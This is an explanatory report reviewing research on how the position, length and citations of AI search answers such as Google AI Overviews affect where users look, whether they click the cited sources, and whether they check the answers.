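# How the placement and format of an AI answer affect whether users check it

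## What checking an AI answer involves and how researchers measure it

Checking an AI answer means comparing it with evidence from outside the answer. An AI answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a query. Search engines used to reply with a page of ranked links, and readers opened some of them to find the answer. Many search engines now put an AI answer on the same page. Google's AI Overview, which appeared in 2024, usually sits above the ranked results and links to the web pages that Google presents as its basis. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also give AI answers, in a conversation. The answer's position, length, citations and other features of format may affect whether readers check it.

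AI answers are now a routine part of searching. In August 2026, 77% of US adults told the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, that they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. The share who saw them often or extremely often was 59%, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Unlike people who open a chatbot, people who type a question into Google have not chosen to ask a language model, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) argue in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many of them may not realise a machine wrote what they are reading. The researchers ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in the spring of 2026, and an AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

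When the results page already shows an answer, many searches can end there. A zero-click search is one in which the user opens no outside website from the results page. The user may have been satisfied or given up, and may also have checked the answer without clicking.

### The steps of a check

Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum. The museum actually opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports this error and describes the three sources that Google linked.

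To check the date, a reader first has to notice that the answer has sources. On a phone, the links can stay hidden until the user taps "Show more". The reader may then hover over a link to see where it leads, open it, find the passage about the opening, compare the dates, and decide whether to keep believing the year was 1987. Any of these steps can fail. The first link led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photos of a visit, with no opening date. The second led to a travel blog that was inexact about the opening. The third led to the Wikipedia article on the museum, which gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader could open all three, doubt the answer, and still need a fourth source to settle the date.

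Other errors are much easier to catch. An AI Overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him as an inductee. A user could have caught the error by clicking the link and searching the page for Ma's name.

Users can check some answers without clicking. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an AI Overview that said there were no credible reports of his death. Directly beneath it was a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding that death. Users can also check an answer against what they already know. A Marley fan who remembers that he died in 1981, and that the museum opened five years later to the day, can work out the correct opening date.

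In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. The most common ways of verifying an answer were looking up more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot supplied, and seeing what other people online had written about the topic. Opening a cited source is therefore only one way to check an answer, though it is the easiest for researchers to count.

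### What each measure captures and misses

Eye trackers record fixations, the short pauses of the eye on one spot. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results* (2025), which covers 2,776 results pages, the average fixation lasted 218 milliseconds. Researchers generally take longer fixations as a sign of closer attention. Gaze data can pick up a check like Punwasi's, in which the eyes move from the answer to a headline below it, but a reader skimming down the page leaves much the same trace. Researchers can infer from a fixation on a citation that the reader probably noticed it, but they can learn very little about whether it changed the reader's mind.

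Cursor movements are easier to collect. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and counted hovers over references as light inspection and clicks as deep verification. Hovers were more frequent than clicks, and neither reached 25% on any system. These labels may not always fit, because a cursor can land on a link by accident, and a user can complete a check without clicking if the preview shows the relevant sentence. Two of the nine systems offered no hover preview, so a low hover rate may reflect the interface rather than the user. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that cursor data may be an incomplete proxy for attention.

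Browsing records are closer to ordinary life because nobody has set the user a task. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues logged a month of browsing by 900 US adults and sorted what each person did after a Google search into five categories: clicking a source in the AI Overview, clicking another result, searching Google again, going to a site not listed on the page, or ending the session, which meant leaving the browser for at least five seconds. Source clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. If the museum reader searches again to confirm the date or goes straight to the museum's website, those checks are recorded as "searching again" and "going elsewhere". Opening the travel blog for fun, without checking anything, counts as a source click.

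The matching also has gaps. Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages in April 2025, after the March browsing had ended, and Google can write a different AI Overview for the same query seconds later. They stored only the first three sources of each AI Overview, so they would have counted a click on a fourth in another category. Such logs are good evidence of how much traffic reaches the sources, but they can overcount or undercount checks.

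Time on the page is even harder to interpret. A user who spends half a minute there may be comparing carefully or slowly reading a long answer, and an expert may spot a mistake in two seconds.

Questionnaires can measure things that behaviour doesn't show, such as how much people trust an answer, but people don't reliably report their own checking. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, only 39 of the 1,000 respondents reported never verifying chatbot answers, while the browsing records show very low source-click rates. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey covered chatbots and counted every kind of verification, however occasional. Still, it is easy to mistake an intention to verify for actual verification. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), which compares people researching with ChatGPT and with Google, reports three written reflections in which participants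 mentioned wanting to verify something but described no verification.

Attitude change, the difference in opinion between people who saw an AI answer and people who did not, measures the answer's influence. A shift in opinion does not by itself show that people failed to check the answer, because a careful reader might also be persuaded by one that was accurate and well argued.

The most direct measure is the number of errors caught. An experimenter plants wrong answers among right ones and counts how many of the wrong ones people accept. This requires questions with known answers, and usually more errors than people would meet in practice. It also doesn't show whether someone caught an error by opening a source or by already knowing the answer. But unlike the other measures, it measures the outcome that checking is supposed to improve.

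### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Experiments need to report both, since a participant who rejects everything will catch every error but also reject every correct answer. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow a machine's output over other available evidence. If Punwasi had read the headline about Hogan's death and still concluded that Hogan was alive, that would have been automation bias. Someone who repeats 1987 as the museum's opening year without having seen another date has overrelied on the answer, but this isn't automation bias because they had no competing evidence to disregard.

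Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measured overreliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Random guesses would match a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time, so a score of 25% does not necessarily mean that anyone relied on the AI.

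Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, whereas much earlier work had treated overreliance as a largely unavoidable result of cognitive bias. They tested this in five maze-solving studies with 731 participants. When the AI offered only a suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve unaided, but made no notable difference in the smaller ones. Written directions ("left, up, right"), which take more work to follow, did not reduce overreliance. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents did. In an exploratory condition with only 15 people, the path turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and overreliance fell to zero.

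If overreliance were a fixed bias, changes in effort and reward should not have affected it this much. However, the setting made checking easier, because participants had practised with feedback on their answers and the AI's path visibly crossed a wall whenever it was wrong. The Facebook page in the Marley case had no comparable sign of an error.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a passage from a trusted source stating that he was born in Ulm lets the person verify the answer. Highlighting the words that led an AI to classify a film review as positive doesn't allow verification, because the rest of the review may be negative. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed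 verification. In the five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. Three of the other 24 showed a similar gain, but in those three, people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and already knew the results, the pattern supports their theory but is not an independent test of it.

### The cost-benefit inequality

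The cost-benefit account fits in one line. Let q be the reader's believed chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss from acting on it, and c the cost of checking. A reader who does not check expects to lose q × L. A reader who does check pays c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, for an expected total of c + q × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper course when

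**q × d × L > c**

The museum date can serve as an example, with checking time and losses both measured in seconds of the reader's time. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that AI Overviews have an error rate of 0.09 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, and this example uses that rate for q. Google objects that these questions do not resemble real searches. Only one of the three linked pages gave 1986 as a possible date, so d is about one third for a reader who opens one at random. Suppose that opening a page and finding the passage takes 60 seconds, and that the reader would give up ten minutes to avoid getting the date wrong in conversation, so L is 600 seconds. Then q × d × L is 0.09 × 1/3 × 600 = 18 seconds, which is less than the 60 seconds needed to check, so the reader does better not to check. For a guidebook writer who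 would lose two hours to a printed mistake, the result is 216 seconds, so the writer should check. Checking breaks even at a loss of 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes.

On these figures, the casual reader who repeats the wrong year has overrelied but has also made a sensible choice. Fok and Weld separate these two judgements. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the AI was right in the particular case, while strategy-graded reliance depends on whether deferring to it could be expected to give the better result. They prefer the strategy-graded version because nobody can know the outcome when deciding. Most experiments still score outcomes, which are easier to observe.

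Recent formal models add some of the factors that the inequality leaves out. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who detects an error must redo the task, which reduces the benefit of checking. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), the reader can also ignore the AI's answer, and once verification takes enough effort, the best choice is always to either trust the answer or ignore it. The simulated user in *PA-User* (2026) has a limited amount of effort, so checking one answer leaves less for the next. People need not do this weighing as an explicit calculation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe it as subconscious, and q in particular is a belief that may be far from accurate.

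Checking an answer can also mislead the reader. Webb found that 52% of AI Overviews were correct but contained at least one claim that the cited sources did not support. A reader who takes missing support as proof of error will reject some correct answers, and the inequality does not account for these mistakes.

Stakes belong mostly to the question. In January 2026 Google removed AI Overviews for some searches about liver tests, after an investigation found that they gave normal ranges without context such as age or sex, as Android Authority reported in *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). For someone holding a test result, L dwarfs a minute of reading. Format acts mainly on the other three terms, in ways that are plausible in advance but need testing:

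| Format feature | Term | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer above the ranked results | c, q | Competing evidence is further down, which raises c; the top position may look like an endorsement, which lowers q |
| Longer answer | c, d | There are more claims to compare, and one opened source covers fewer of them |
| Fluent, polished prose | q | The answer seems less likely to be wrong |
| Links to sources | c, q | Evidence is nearer, but its presence is reassuring |
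| Quoted passage beside a claim | c, d | The reader need not search the page, and a relevant passage exposes a mismatch |
| Confidence cue | q | Doubt rises or falls with the stated confidence |

Citations can make readers more or less likely to check an answer. Suppose a panel showing the relevant passage cuts the time needed to check the museum date from 60 seconds to 10. The casual reader's expected benefit of 18 seconds now exceeds that time, so a check is worthwhile. But if seeing sources also lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of error from 9% to 3%, the benefit drops to 6 seconds and checking is no longer worthwhile. Which effect is larger depends on the reader and the design, and measuring it requires an experiment that varies the citations and counts the errors people catch.

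## Where people look when an AI answer heads the results page

A check like Stephen Punwasi's, which relied on a headline beneath the AI Overview, works only if the reader looks below the answer. Researchers have tracked search engine users' eyes since the early 2000s, so they can compare where people look now with where they looked before AI answers existed.

### Attention before AI answers

For *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search* (2004), Granka, Joachims and Gay gave students ten questions to answer with Google and recorded complete eye movements for 26 of them. The students took 7.8 seconds on average to choose a result. They looked at the first and second results for almost the same time but clicked the first far more often. Fixation time dropped sharply after the second result, then levelled off from the sixth to the tenth. The researchers attributed this to scrolling,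 since only the first five or six results fitted on the screen and rank mattered less once people had moved down the page.

*An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies, which found that people look most at the top left of the results page, even when the results there are not relevant. Researchers call this pattern the golden triangle or the F-pattern.

This pattern makes a useful result harder to find when it is further down the page. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search*, people took longer to find a result placed low on the first page and more often failed to find it, partly because they rarely looked there. Those people were searching for something, whereas a reader satisfied with an AI answer has less reason to look for a result that contradicts it.

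People also treat a high position as a recommendation. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) found that searchers were more likely to choose results near the top even when the researchers had rearranged them. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) repeated a 2007 experiment in which students had trusted Google's ranking more than their own judgement of relevance. Position still influenced the 25 new participants, but so did relevance. Lewandowski's research group has since used eye tracking to study AI Overviews in *Visual cues and trust in AI-generated search results* (Brüning Genannt Wolter, Haase and colleagues, 2026).

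### One direct answer above the links

Before language models wrote answers, search engines already showed short passages from web pages above the ranked results. Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020), in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they looked for answers to 20 questions, such as what can cause a rash. Six people saw only ranked results, twelve also saw one passage of about 50 words above them, and the other twelve saw five passages in a carousel, a box that shows one at a time.

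The single passage was useful for half of the questions and on topic but unhelpful for the other half. For a question about the difference between Medicare and Medicaid, for instance, the passage participants saw above the results was a warning about callers who ask for financial information.

When participants saw only ranked results, they looked at the results page for an average of 12.5 seconds and at the pages they opened for 51.2 seconds. With a useful passage in the answer box, they spent 19.2 seconds on the results page, about half of it on the passage, and 31.7 seconds on opened pages. Spending less time on opened pages is sensible if the passage is right, but participants also spent less time there, 35.2 seconds, when the passage was useless. They opened no page at all in 5% of those searches, compared with under 2% when they saw only ranked results. Wu and colleagues suggest that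 people may sometimes trust the answer box too much.

The evidence for this is thin. The comparison group had only six people, who may have been more thorough than the others. Participants also noticed the difference in quality. They looked at useless passages for 6.5 seconds, compared with 9.5 for better ones, and moved on to the ranked results sooner. The study did not test passages that answer the question wrongly, which are harder to dismiss than passages that fail to answer it.

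The carousel drew even more attention, taking over 70% of the fixation time on the results page. Participants looked at about four of its five passages, and the fifth got slightly more of their gaze than the first ranked result. When the first passage was useless, people usually went on to the next passage rather than down to the ranked results. Readers might therefore be more likely to see conflicting evidence if it were inside the answer box than below it. However, Wu and colleagues caution that the carousel may have attracted people because it was new to them.

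### Gaze on AI Overviews

Allawati and colleagues used the text of real AI Overviews. In late 2025, 36 participants each completed ten search tasks in a laboratory in Melbourne. Each task began with a short scenario, such as one in which the participant gives regularly to charity, worries about giving less than others, and wants to know how much the average American donates in a year. Participants then clicked a link to open a copy of a Google results page for a ready-made query, with an AI Overview above ten ranked results. They could open results and take as long as they liked, but they could not search again.

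On average, participants spent 27.3 seconds of fixation time on the AI Overview and 14.8 seconds on all ten ranked results combined, although the ranked results had 2.8 times as many words. Participants still looked most at the top left, where the AI Overview had replaced the first result. The part visible without scrolling, about 44% of the page, received four times as much fixation time as the rest. Single fixations lasted about 232 milliseconds in both parts, so the upper part received more time because people fixated on it more often.

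Longer texts take longer to read, so Allawati and colleagues also divided the fixation time on each region by the number of words in it:

**time per word = total fixation time on the region ÷ number of words in the region**

The averages imply an AI Overview of roughly 160 words. If a person looks at one for 27.3 seconds, they spend about 171 milliseconds per word (27,300 ÷ 160). Across participants, the average time per word was 170 milliseconds for the AI Overview, 99.5 for the first ranked result, 70 for the second and 55 for the third. People therefore looked at the AI Overview for longer than its length alone would explain.

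The measure counts every word, including unread ones, so someone who studies the first half of an AI Overview and ignores the second can get the same score as someone who skims all of it. The scores for low-ranked results are also too high. All ten results together scored 34 milliseconds per word, less than any of them scored separately, which is possible only if the separate averages leave out cases in which nobody looked at the result.

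Something besides position probably contributes to the long gaze at the AI Overview. Allawati and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked most at the first ranked result, even though advertisements came before it. They speculate that their own participants read the AI Overview because it interested them. Testing this would require moving the AI Overview elsewhere on the page, which they leave to future work.

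The kind of task may also affect where people look. For tasks that mainly involved recalling facts, participants looked at the AI Overview for 32.9 seconds and the ranked results for 13.5 seconds. For tasks that required analysis, the times were 26.0 and 14.1 seconds. The gap was smallest for interpreting and summarising information, at 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, and was not statistically significant. People may turn to the ranked results more when they want to understand a subject. However, the categories had unequal numbers of tasks, and Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent on direct answers between simple factual questions and more complex ones.

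### Whether AI Overviews take attention from the links

Allawati and colleagues compared their results with those of Wu and colleagues. The first ranked result received 31% of fixation time when people saw only ranked results, 20% when they saw one useful passage above the results, and 9% when they saw an AI Overview. On pages with only ranked results, the fourth and fifth results received 11% and 7%, so Allawati and colleagues suggest that the AI Overview may in effect push the first result down to fourth or fifth place.

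But a share can shrink even if people look at the result for just as long, because the answer adds reading to the page. Multiplying each share by the average fixation time on the page gives a rough estimate of the seconds spent on the first result:

| | Only ranked results | One useful passage on top | AI Overview on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fixation time on the answer | none | 0.50 | 0.59 |
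| Share on the first ranked result | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Fixation time on the whole page | 12.5 s | 19.2 s | 45.7 s |
| Estimated time on the first ranked result | 3.9 s | 3.8 s | 4.1 s |

By this estimate, people looked at the first result for about four seconds in all three cases. They looked at the fourth result on a page with only ranked results for about 1.4 seconds, considerably less than at the first result under an AI Overview. Time spent on the ranked results as a whole was also no lower under an AI Overview, at 14.8 seconds compared with 12.5 seconds when they were alone on the page.

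These numbers aren't enough to conclude that AI Overviews don't reduce attention to the links, because the two studies had different participants, tasks and page designs. Their shares also have different bases, adding up to about 0.90 for AI Overview pages and about 1 in Wu and colleagues' study. A proper test would have similar people do similar searches with and without an AI Overview, but Allawati and colleagues had no condition without one.

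In a study at HEC Montréal, a business school, participants searched for information and for a product to buy, once with AI Overviews and once without, as members of the team explained in Stuff (2025). Rolon-Merette, Yuzan Guo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generative AI Summaries Do Not Increase User Engagement* that visual attention increased for the AI summaries, with no significant difference in clicks. More attention to the summary need not mean less for the links, since people can spend longer on the page. The clicks result is also weak evidence that there was no difference, and browsing records from many more people give a better idea of the effect.

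### Whether a longer look is a check

People who look at an AI Overview for a long time may be scrutinizing it or just reading it. The pace in the Melbourne study suggests ordinary, fairly quick reading. Participants averaged 170 milliseconds per word, or about 350 words a minute, which is faster than most adults read prose. The average participant probably skimmed or skipped part of the text, though individuals varied widely. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people spent 9.5 seconds on a useful passage, and these passages averaged 55 words. That is about 173 milliseconds per word, nearly the same pace. AI Overviews may have received more time than those passages mainly because they were longer.

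The order in which people look at things would be more informative. Someone who compares an answer with the ranked results is likely to look down at a result and then back up at the answer. Wu and colleagues found that people made fewer upward eye movements when the page had a direct answer than when it had only ranked results. They interpret this as people saving effort because they no longer needed to go back for information. People may also have done less comparing. The finding isn't conclusive, since a reader can look at the answer once, remember it, and notice a contradiction further down.

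Participants in the Melbourne study said that they checked, or at least that checking was necessary. Of the 33 who answered written questions about trust, 15 found the ranked results more trustworthy, 12 found the AI Overviews more trustworthy, and six gave mixed answers or saw no difference. On usefulness, 15 preferred the AI Overviews and 12 the ranked results. Those who trusted the AI Overviews mostly mentioned convenience, which is not evidence that an answer is right.

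Eight participants mentioned a need to check the AI Overviews. One trusted them but added, "I do double-check with the traditional search results". Another, who was neutral about which source was more trustworthy, described using the ranked results to confirm the AI Overview. So at least some people see the ranked results as a way to check the answer above them. But Allawati and colleagues did not match these remarks to the same people's eye movements, so it is unclear whether the eight looked at the ranked results more than the others did.

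Four participants were concerned that the AI Overviews did not cite their sources. The researchers had removed the original reference links because they caused complications with the eye-tracking equipment. Without the links, participants may have been more suspicious than they would be on Google, and may have looked in the ranked results for evidence they would normally have sought through a citation. The 14.8 seconds they spent on ranked results may therefore not be typical of a real Google page, and the study can't show how often people look at citations.

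The participants also weren't typical searchers, since about three quarters were under 29 and all had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers left out health, medicine and politics to avoid causing discomfort, which removed many of the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm and readers would have the most reason to check. The study supports the claim that AI Overviews get most of the attention on a results page, but because it planted no errors, it can't show how many mistakes people would have noticed there.

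### Cursor movements in everyday searches

In *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), the search analyst Eric Van Buskirk examined US searches that people made for their own purposes in February and March 2026. The records contained the cursor's position once a second, for up to a minute per search. The findings are based on samples of 74,848 and 99,994 searches, which are smaller than the 846,000 in the title.

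People stayed on the results page longer when it had an AI Overview. Among those looking for information, 45% were still active after 21 seconds, compared with 22% without one. The difference was largest among people who typed the name of a brand or website, of whom 46% were still active with an AI Overview and 12% without one. With an AI Overview, the cursor was motionless 44% of the time rather than 29%, but it covered more of the visible page.

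With an AI Overview, 59% of people scrolled back up at some point, compared with 51% without one. Among those who scrolled back up, upward movement made up 47.5% of the median person's scrolling with an AI Overview and 27% without one. Van Buskirk takes this as a sign that people were actively comparing what they had read.

Some of the people who scrolled back up may well have been checking the AI Overview, for example because they found a different date in a ranked result and wanted to compare the two. But people also scroll up if they skip the AI Overview, find nothing useful below it and return to read it for the first time. The finding also seems to conflict with the decline in upward eye movements that Wu and colleagues observed. The difference might be due to layout, since their participants could see a short passage and several results at once and look back without scrolling, whereas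 a long AI Overview can push the ranked results off the screen.

The source is another reason for caution. Search Engine Journal is a trade publication, and the article advises companies on how to present themselves in search results. The data came from Surfer SEO, whose audience is interested in marketing, and Van Buskirk acknowledges that these people may be better at searching than most. Cursor position is also only a rough measure of where people look, and it was recorded once a second, which is long enough for several eye fixations.

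A larger problem is that Google didn't assign AI Overviews at random. Xu and colleagues found that Google shows them far more often for questions than for other queries. People may spend longer on questions whether or not the page has an AI Overview. Van Buskirk compared searches of the same broad type, but this removes only some of the difference. Among people who type a brand name, those who get an AI Overview may have a question about the brand, while those who don't may be using Google as a shortcut to its website and would leave the page quickly anyway.

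## How an AI answer at the top of the page changes clicking

People click less on results pages that have an AI Overview, but this may partly be due to the kinds of queries for which Google shows one. Researchers have accounted for this by adjusting for query type and by hiding AI Overviews from randomly chosen users.

### Browsing records from 900 Americans

Chapekis and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. These adults entered 68,879 different queries into Google, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked a ranked result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended the browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 16% of visits to pages without one.

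The two sets of pages came from different kinds of searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier report on the same data, found AI Overviews on 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a short query may only want to reach a particular website, and will then click through to it regardless of what else the page shows.

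To allow for such differences, Chapekis and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how the odds of a click change with each feature of a search. The odds are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. The model included the number of words in the query, whether it began with a question word, and whether it had both a noun and a verb. It also gave each person their own baseline, so that a few habitual clickers would not distort the result. It estimates the difference an AI Overview makes as:

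**change in log-odds of a click = −0.681 + 0.123 × question + 0.124 × noun and verb + 0.019 × number of words**

"Question" and "noun and verb" are each 1 if the query has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. For a two-word query with neither feature, the sum is −0.64, so the odds of a click are 47% lower with an AI Overview. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the sum is −0.24, and the odds are 21% lower. This assumes that the model used the plain word count. The difference persists after the adjustment but is smaller for the long questions that most often produce AI Overviews.

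The adjustment can't account for what the person searching wanted. "Who was the first person to walk on the moon" and "who sells the best shoes to wear on the beach" are similar in form, but someone asking the first question needs only a name, while someone asking the second probably needs to visit a shop's website. Chapekis and colleagues therefore make no causal claim.

Collecting the results pages in April also created errors. Some pages that had an AI Overview in April probably had none when the person saw them in March, and some that had none in April probably had one in March. If these errors were unrelated to whether people clicked, they made the two groups look more alike, and the real difference is larger than the recorded one. The ranked results could also have changed. If someone clicked a result that had disappeared by April, the researchers would have recorded that person as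 leaving Google for an unlisted site, which would make both click rates too low.

The 1% figure for cited sources could be too low or too high. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources, the most that Google showed on a desktop page until the user asked for more, so they missed clicks by people who opened the full list. Those people may have been unusually careful checkers. The researchers also credited the AI Overview with any click on a link that appeared both there and in the ranked results, which may have inflated the figure. These errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion that people rarely clicked the sources.

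### Hiding AI Overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of AI Overviews with a field experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 US adults who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. For 396 people, Google looked as usual. For 374 others, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

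Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites when they saw the AI Overview, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it. With the AI Overview, 72% of these searches ended without a click to an outside website, compared with 54% without it, so the AI Overview prevented a visit in about 18 of every 100.

Searches with at least one click averaged about 1.4 clicks with the AI Overview (0.38 clicks per search ÷ 0.28 of searches with a click) and 1.3 without it (0.61 ÷ 0.46). People who clicked opened about as many pages either way, so the AI Overview mainly affected whether they clicked at all.

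On the other 58% of searches, Google produced no AI Overview, so the extension had nothing to hide. Agarwal and Sen used these searches as a placebo test, because if people in the hidden group were simply more inclined to click, they would have clicked more here too. They averaged 0.66 clicks per search, compared with 0.63 among people who saw Google as usual, a difference that was not statistically significant.

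The placebo queries also help in judging the browsing records. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches averaged 0.38 clicks with an AI Overview and 0.63 without one, a difference of 0.25. The randomized comparison gives almost the same difference, 0.23, so the choice of queries barely distorted the simple comparison in this sample. The distortion may be larger in the 2025 browsing data, but the experiment makes it more likely that AI Overviews caused much of the difference there.

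A June 2026 revision changed the results little. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that AI Overviews reduced outside clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. The marketing news site PPC Land gives the revised averages as 0.37 clicks with an AI Overview and 0.62 without. The researchers also swapped the groups' conditions after the first two weeks. Clicks then rose among people who lost their AI Overviews and fell among those who began to see them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

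Hiding AI Overviews raised clicks by about 0.28 per search among people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable using AI tools, compared with 0.15 among everyone else. With AI Overviews hidden, the two groups clicked about equally often. People's trust in AI-generated information made no statistically clear difference to the size of the increase.

Hiding AI Overviews did not make people less satisfied. Both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview with Seufert, Agarwal cautioned that participants answered only after two weeks and may have forgotten small gains in convenience. The ratings also can't show whether people found correct information, since someone who leaves with the wrong opening date for the Marley museum may still be satisfied.

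AI Mode reduced clicks further, to 0.36 per search, compared with 0.52 for people who used Google as usual (counting all searches, with or without an AI Overview). Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which would tend to raise the AI Mode figure. But many people in this group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who remained were no longer a random sample, and the researchers describe these results as exploratory. Even those who stayed rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the other groups.

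### The AI Overview's position

More than 80% of the AI Overviews in the experiment were at the very top of the page, and these accounted for nearly all of the effect:

| Position of the AI Overview | Clicks per search, AI Overview shown | Clicks per search, AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

When the AI Overview was at the top, the first ranked result lost the most clicks, going from 0.23 to 0.12 clicks per search. This fits the eye-tracking evidence that readers give the AI Overview the attention they once gave the first result.

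Google decided where to put each AI Overview, and the searches in the two rows differed, so we can't conclude that moving AI Overviews down the page would restore the lost clicks. If the searches had been alike, people would have clicked equally often once the extension hid the AI Overviews, but the averages were 0.60 and 0.69.

Query type could explain much of the pattern. PPC Land reports that, in the revised paper, hiding AI Overviews added 0.26 clicks to the average search for information. It had no measurable effect when people wanted to reach a particular website or do something such as buy a product, although there were fewer of these searches. If Google tends to place AI Overviews lower for shoppers, they might click just as often if the AI Overview were at the top. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that only an experiment could isolate the effect of position. An extension like theirs could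 run one by moving AI Overviews down the page for a random half of users.

If position does matter, it may be because people treat the top position as an endorsement. It may also be because they read from the top and stop when they have an answer, so a good ranked result above the AI Overview gets the click first.

### Why the click rates are hard to compare

The two studies report very different levels of clicking. In the browsing records, people clicked a ranked result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. In the experiment, people who used Google as usual clicked through to an outside website on about half of such searches. The measures differ in several ways:

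| | Chapekis and colleagues | Agarwal and Sen |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2025 | January and February 2026 |
| People | A panel recruited to represent US adults | Active desktop Chrome users who volunteered for paid studies |
| Measure | Share of visits on which the next page matched a ranked result | Number of clicks to outside websites per search |
| With an AI Overview | 8% | 0.38 |
| Without an AI Overview | 15% | 0.61 |
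| Searches without an AI Overview | Queries for which Google produced none | Queries for which the extension hid it |

A search can lead to several clicks, so 0.38 clicks per search may come from fewer than 38% of searches. The browsing records contain 91,121 visits for 68,879 queries. A person who opens a result and goes back to the results page may add a second visit, which lowers the click rate per visit. Chapekis and colleagues had to infer each click from the next address in the log, whereas the extension recorded clicks directly.

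The proportional differences are easier to compare. With an AI Overview, the click rate was 47% lower in the browsing records, and the experiment found 38% fewer clicks. If a study misses the same proportion of clicks on pages with and without an AI Overview, both click rates will be too low, but the proportional difference between them won't change.

Clicks on cited sources are also reported as shares of different totals. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that cited sources received about 8% of all clicks. Sen told Seufert that this was higher than the figure in the Pew study, but Pew's 1% is a share of visits. Pew's panelists clicked a cited source about once for every eight clicks on a ranked result, so cited sources received roughly 11% of their clicks. In both studies, cited sources received about a tenth of the clicks that users still made.

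The share can be larger for an individual website. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of Google's AI features to estimate how many of its clicks came from them. This single-site estimate is compatible with a low overall click rate, since a frequently cited site can get many visits even if few readers click.

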